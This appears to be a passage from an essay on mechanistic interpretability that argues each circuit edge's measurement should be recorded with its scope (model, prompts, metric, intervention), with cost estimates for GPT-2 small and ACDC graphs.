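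Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't test what they contribute to predictions.

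An edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 can't be copied to another model. A researcher can restate it in terms of roles, such as "a head that passes on information about the repeated name affects the query of a head that copies a name", then look for heads with those roles in the new model and measure the edge between them. The old record helps the researcher decide what to test, but the new measurement needs its own record.

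### Is usefulness enough?

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. They are replying to a 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which argues that researchers should choose measurable tasks related to their ultimate goals and judge interpretability by success on them. The same reply applies to the objection that how edges are recorded, merged and reused doesn't matter if the graph helps with a practical task.

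The objection is right about narrow uses. If someone wants to delete heads from a model that will only answer one kind of question, testing the smaller model on those questions is enough. But that test has a scope too, and success may have nothing to do with the graph. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, training only the 800 components a circuit search had picked for arithmetic gave better accuracy than training the whole model. Training 800 random components, with the same split between attention and MLP blocks, worked about as well. Without this comparison, the first result would have looked like a success for the circuit. The chosen components did beat random ones when the circuit was larger.

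Recording the scope of each edge adds some work, but most of the record takes no extra computation. Every edge from one experiment shares the same model, prompts, metric and intervention, so researchers can write these down once and store only the results for each edge. For GPT-2 small, saving the effect of each of its 32,491 edges on each of 1,500 prompts takes about 195 megabytes. A diagram needs only a caption such as "GPT-2 small, 15 IOI templates, logit difference, noising with random names, other heads frozen".

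Measuring the effects properly takes computation, but a finished graph has few edges to test. Testing every edge in ACDC's 68-edge graph for year completion on 1,500 prompts would take about 102,000 patched runs. Fewer prompts are often enough. With the invented standard deviation of 0.80, an ordinary interval of ±0.1 takes about 250 prompts. Asiaee's low counts are weaker evidence that few prompts are enough, because those circuits recovered nearly all of the behaviour on most prompts, and edge effects usually vary more.

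Testing many scopes takes the most work. Five input classes, three replacements and three metrics make 45 combinations, but the metrics can share runs, which leaves 15 sets of experiments. A record with one tested scope and a list of the untested ones is already usable, so nobody has to run all 15.
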